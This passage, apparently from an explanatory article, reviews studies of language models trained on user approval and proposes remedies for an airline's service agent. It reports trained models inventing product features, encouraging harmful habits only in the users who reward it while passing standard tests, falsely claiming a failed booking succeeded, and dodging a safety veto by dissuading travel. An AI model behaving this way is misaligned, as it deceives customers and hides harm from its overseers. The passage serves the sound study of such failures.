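| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart when they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes over and over to a user who was still typing. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

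A more important finding for an airline, whose agent often has to refuse requests, is that the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals because users rarely give them a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract these penalties.

### Training on simulated audiences

Competition for customers could strengthen this incentive. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract engagement on social media. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each gave their thoughts and chose a message. The model learned to imitate the message that most of them chose. In a second version, called text feedback, it also learned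 to predict the audience's thoughts.

GPT-4o compared each message with its source to find false or misleading claims, using 1,024 new cases per task. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task and model | Win rate of trained model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
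| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. For example, after training, a model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Populist language in the election messages also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

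The paper's summary makes the pattern look more consistent than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise is about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged as many after training as before. The result for Qwen on social media is much stronger, with misleading posts rising from about 17 to 49.

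The simulated audience may exaggerate the reward for lying. It received only the two messages, so it could not detect invented details, whereas a real buyer can read the specifications or return the product. The results also depended on how the audience was described. When facts such as age and income replaced the biographies, training still raised win rates, but election disinformation did not change on average.

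In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated 55.9%. This shows that the pitches had also become more persuasive to people. But the participants never received a product, so the test can't show whether they would have stayed satisfied.

It is also uncertain how well GPT-4o detects misleading claims. El and Zou checked its verdicts by hand on 20 examples of each kind of harm. It recognised 8 of 10 misleading sales pitches and raised no false alarms on 10 honest ones. Ten honest pitches are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would account for every pitch that GPT-4o flagged from the untrained Qwen. An equal false-alarm rate for both models wouldn't create a difference between them, but a more enthusiastic style might trigger more false alarms.

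### Harm that averages hide

Training on approval can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users, some of whom asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as drug use. In one experiment, 98% of the users rewarded sound advice and 2% rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habit. The trained model identified the 2% from their descriptions and encouraged the habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

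Even if the model gives harmful advice to every user in the smaller group, the overall rate is only 2%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

Later studies of real users support parts of this result, but none tested whether a model had learned to target particular people. Han and colleagues found that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be emotionally involved. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations, and replies to vulnerable users more often had the potential to distort their beliefs or decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a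 share too small to affect an average.

At an airline, the susceptible customers might be those who rarely fly. A frequent flyer will probably notice a false claim about refunds and give it a thumbs down, but a first-time flyer may believe it and thank the agent. The airline should compare error rates for frequent and infrequent flyers, using real conversations that contain the cues an agent could have learned to associate with each group.

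### What users know that fixed criteria miss

Users' ratings are still worth using. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of users. A user knows whether an answer solved the problem and whether it was too long. For example, a parent would probably have given a thumbs down to the 10,000-character answer about a baby's fever that a model learned to write from a medical rubric.

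Ratings can also predict how users will react to a new model. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received. But none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so this doesn't show that the prediction would stay accurate for a model optimised to earn them.

Users also exposed the flattery in the GPT-4o update, by complaining publicly about behaviour that the thumbs ratings had rewarded. These users were probably not typical, but OpenAI learned from their comments what to look for. An airline that collects ratings should therefore invite comments too, especially from customers who have since found out whether the agent's answer was true.

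### Rating the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating after the user has seen the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping assistants. During training, a language model played the customer, chose a product and rated the assistant. One assistant learned from ratings given immediately after the conversation, and it began to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. The other learned from ratings given after the software had simulated what the customer would discover after buying the product.

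The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two assistants. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

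The first ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test based on them would have shown no difference between an assistant that misled people and one that didn't. This is strong evidence for delaying the rating, but the task was unusually simple. Buyers learned one clear fact straight away, while an airline might have to wait weeks to find out whether a refund arrived, and many customers would ignore a second request for a rating. Delaying the rating also won't help when a customer is still angry about a correct refusal.

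### Expert vetoes and checks

Another remedy is to let experts veto a release, as OpenAI has now committed to doing. The GPT-4o update is a good argument for this, because testers sensed a problem that the metrics didn't show. But it is a single case, and OpenAI hasn't published how often testers object to versions that turn out to be fine. A veto is more useful if the experts read real conversations and record what is wrong with them, because developers can also use those comments to correct a judge, as Databricks does.

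An automatic veto is cheaper but easier to get around. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In one task, an agent tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the customer couldn't see. Without the veto, the agent learned to claim the booking had succeeded. With the veto, it stopped lying but learned to talk customers out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York. Adding general safety examples to the training data worked even worse. In the therapy task, they barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the problem harder to detect.

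Developers can also limit how much approval counts. With the lower weight, Meta's chatbot still received 9.7% more hearts and lost much less helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest going further and rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, though they haven't tested this. An airline could similarly count a thumbs up only if the conversation passes its checks for policy and truthfulness. Flattering wrong answers in the earlier example would then earn nothing, and blunt correct ones would still earn approval 60% of the time. The agent could still be rewarded for faults that the checks miss, so supervisors should regularly read some of the conversations that customers rated highest.
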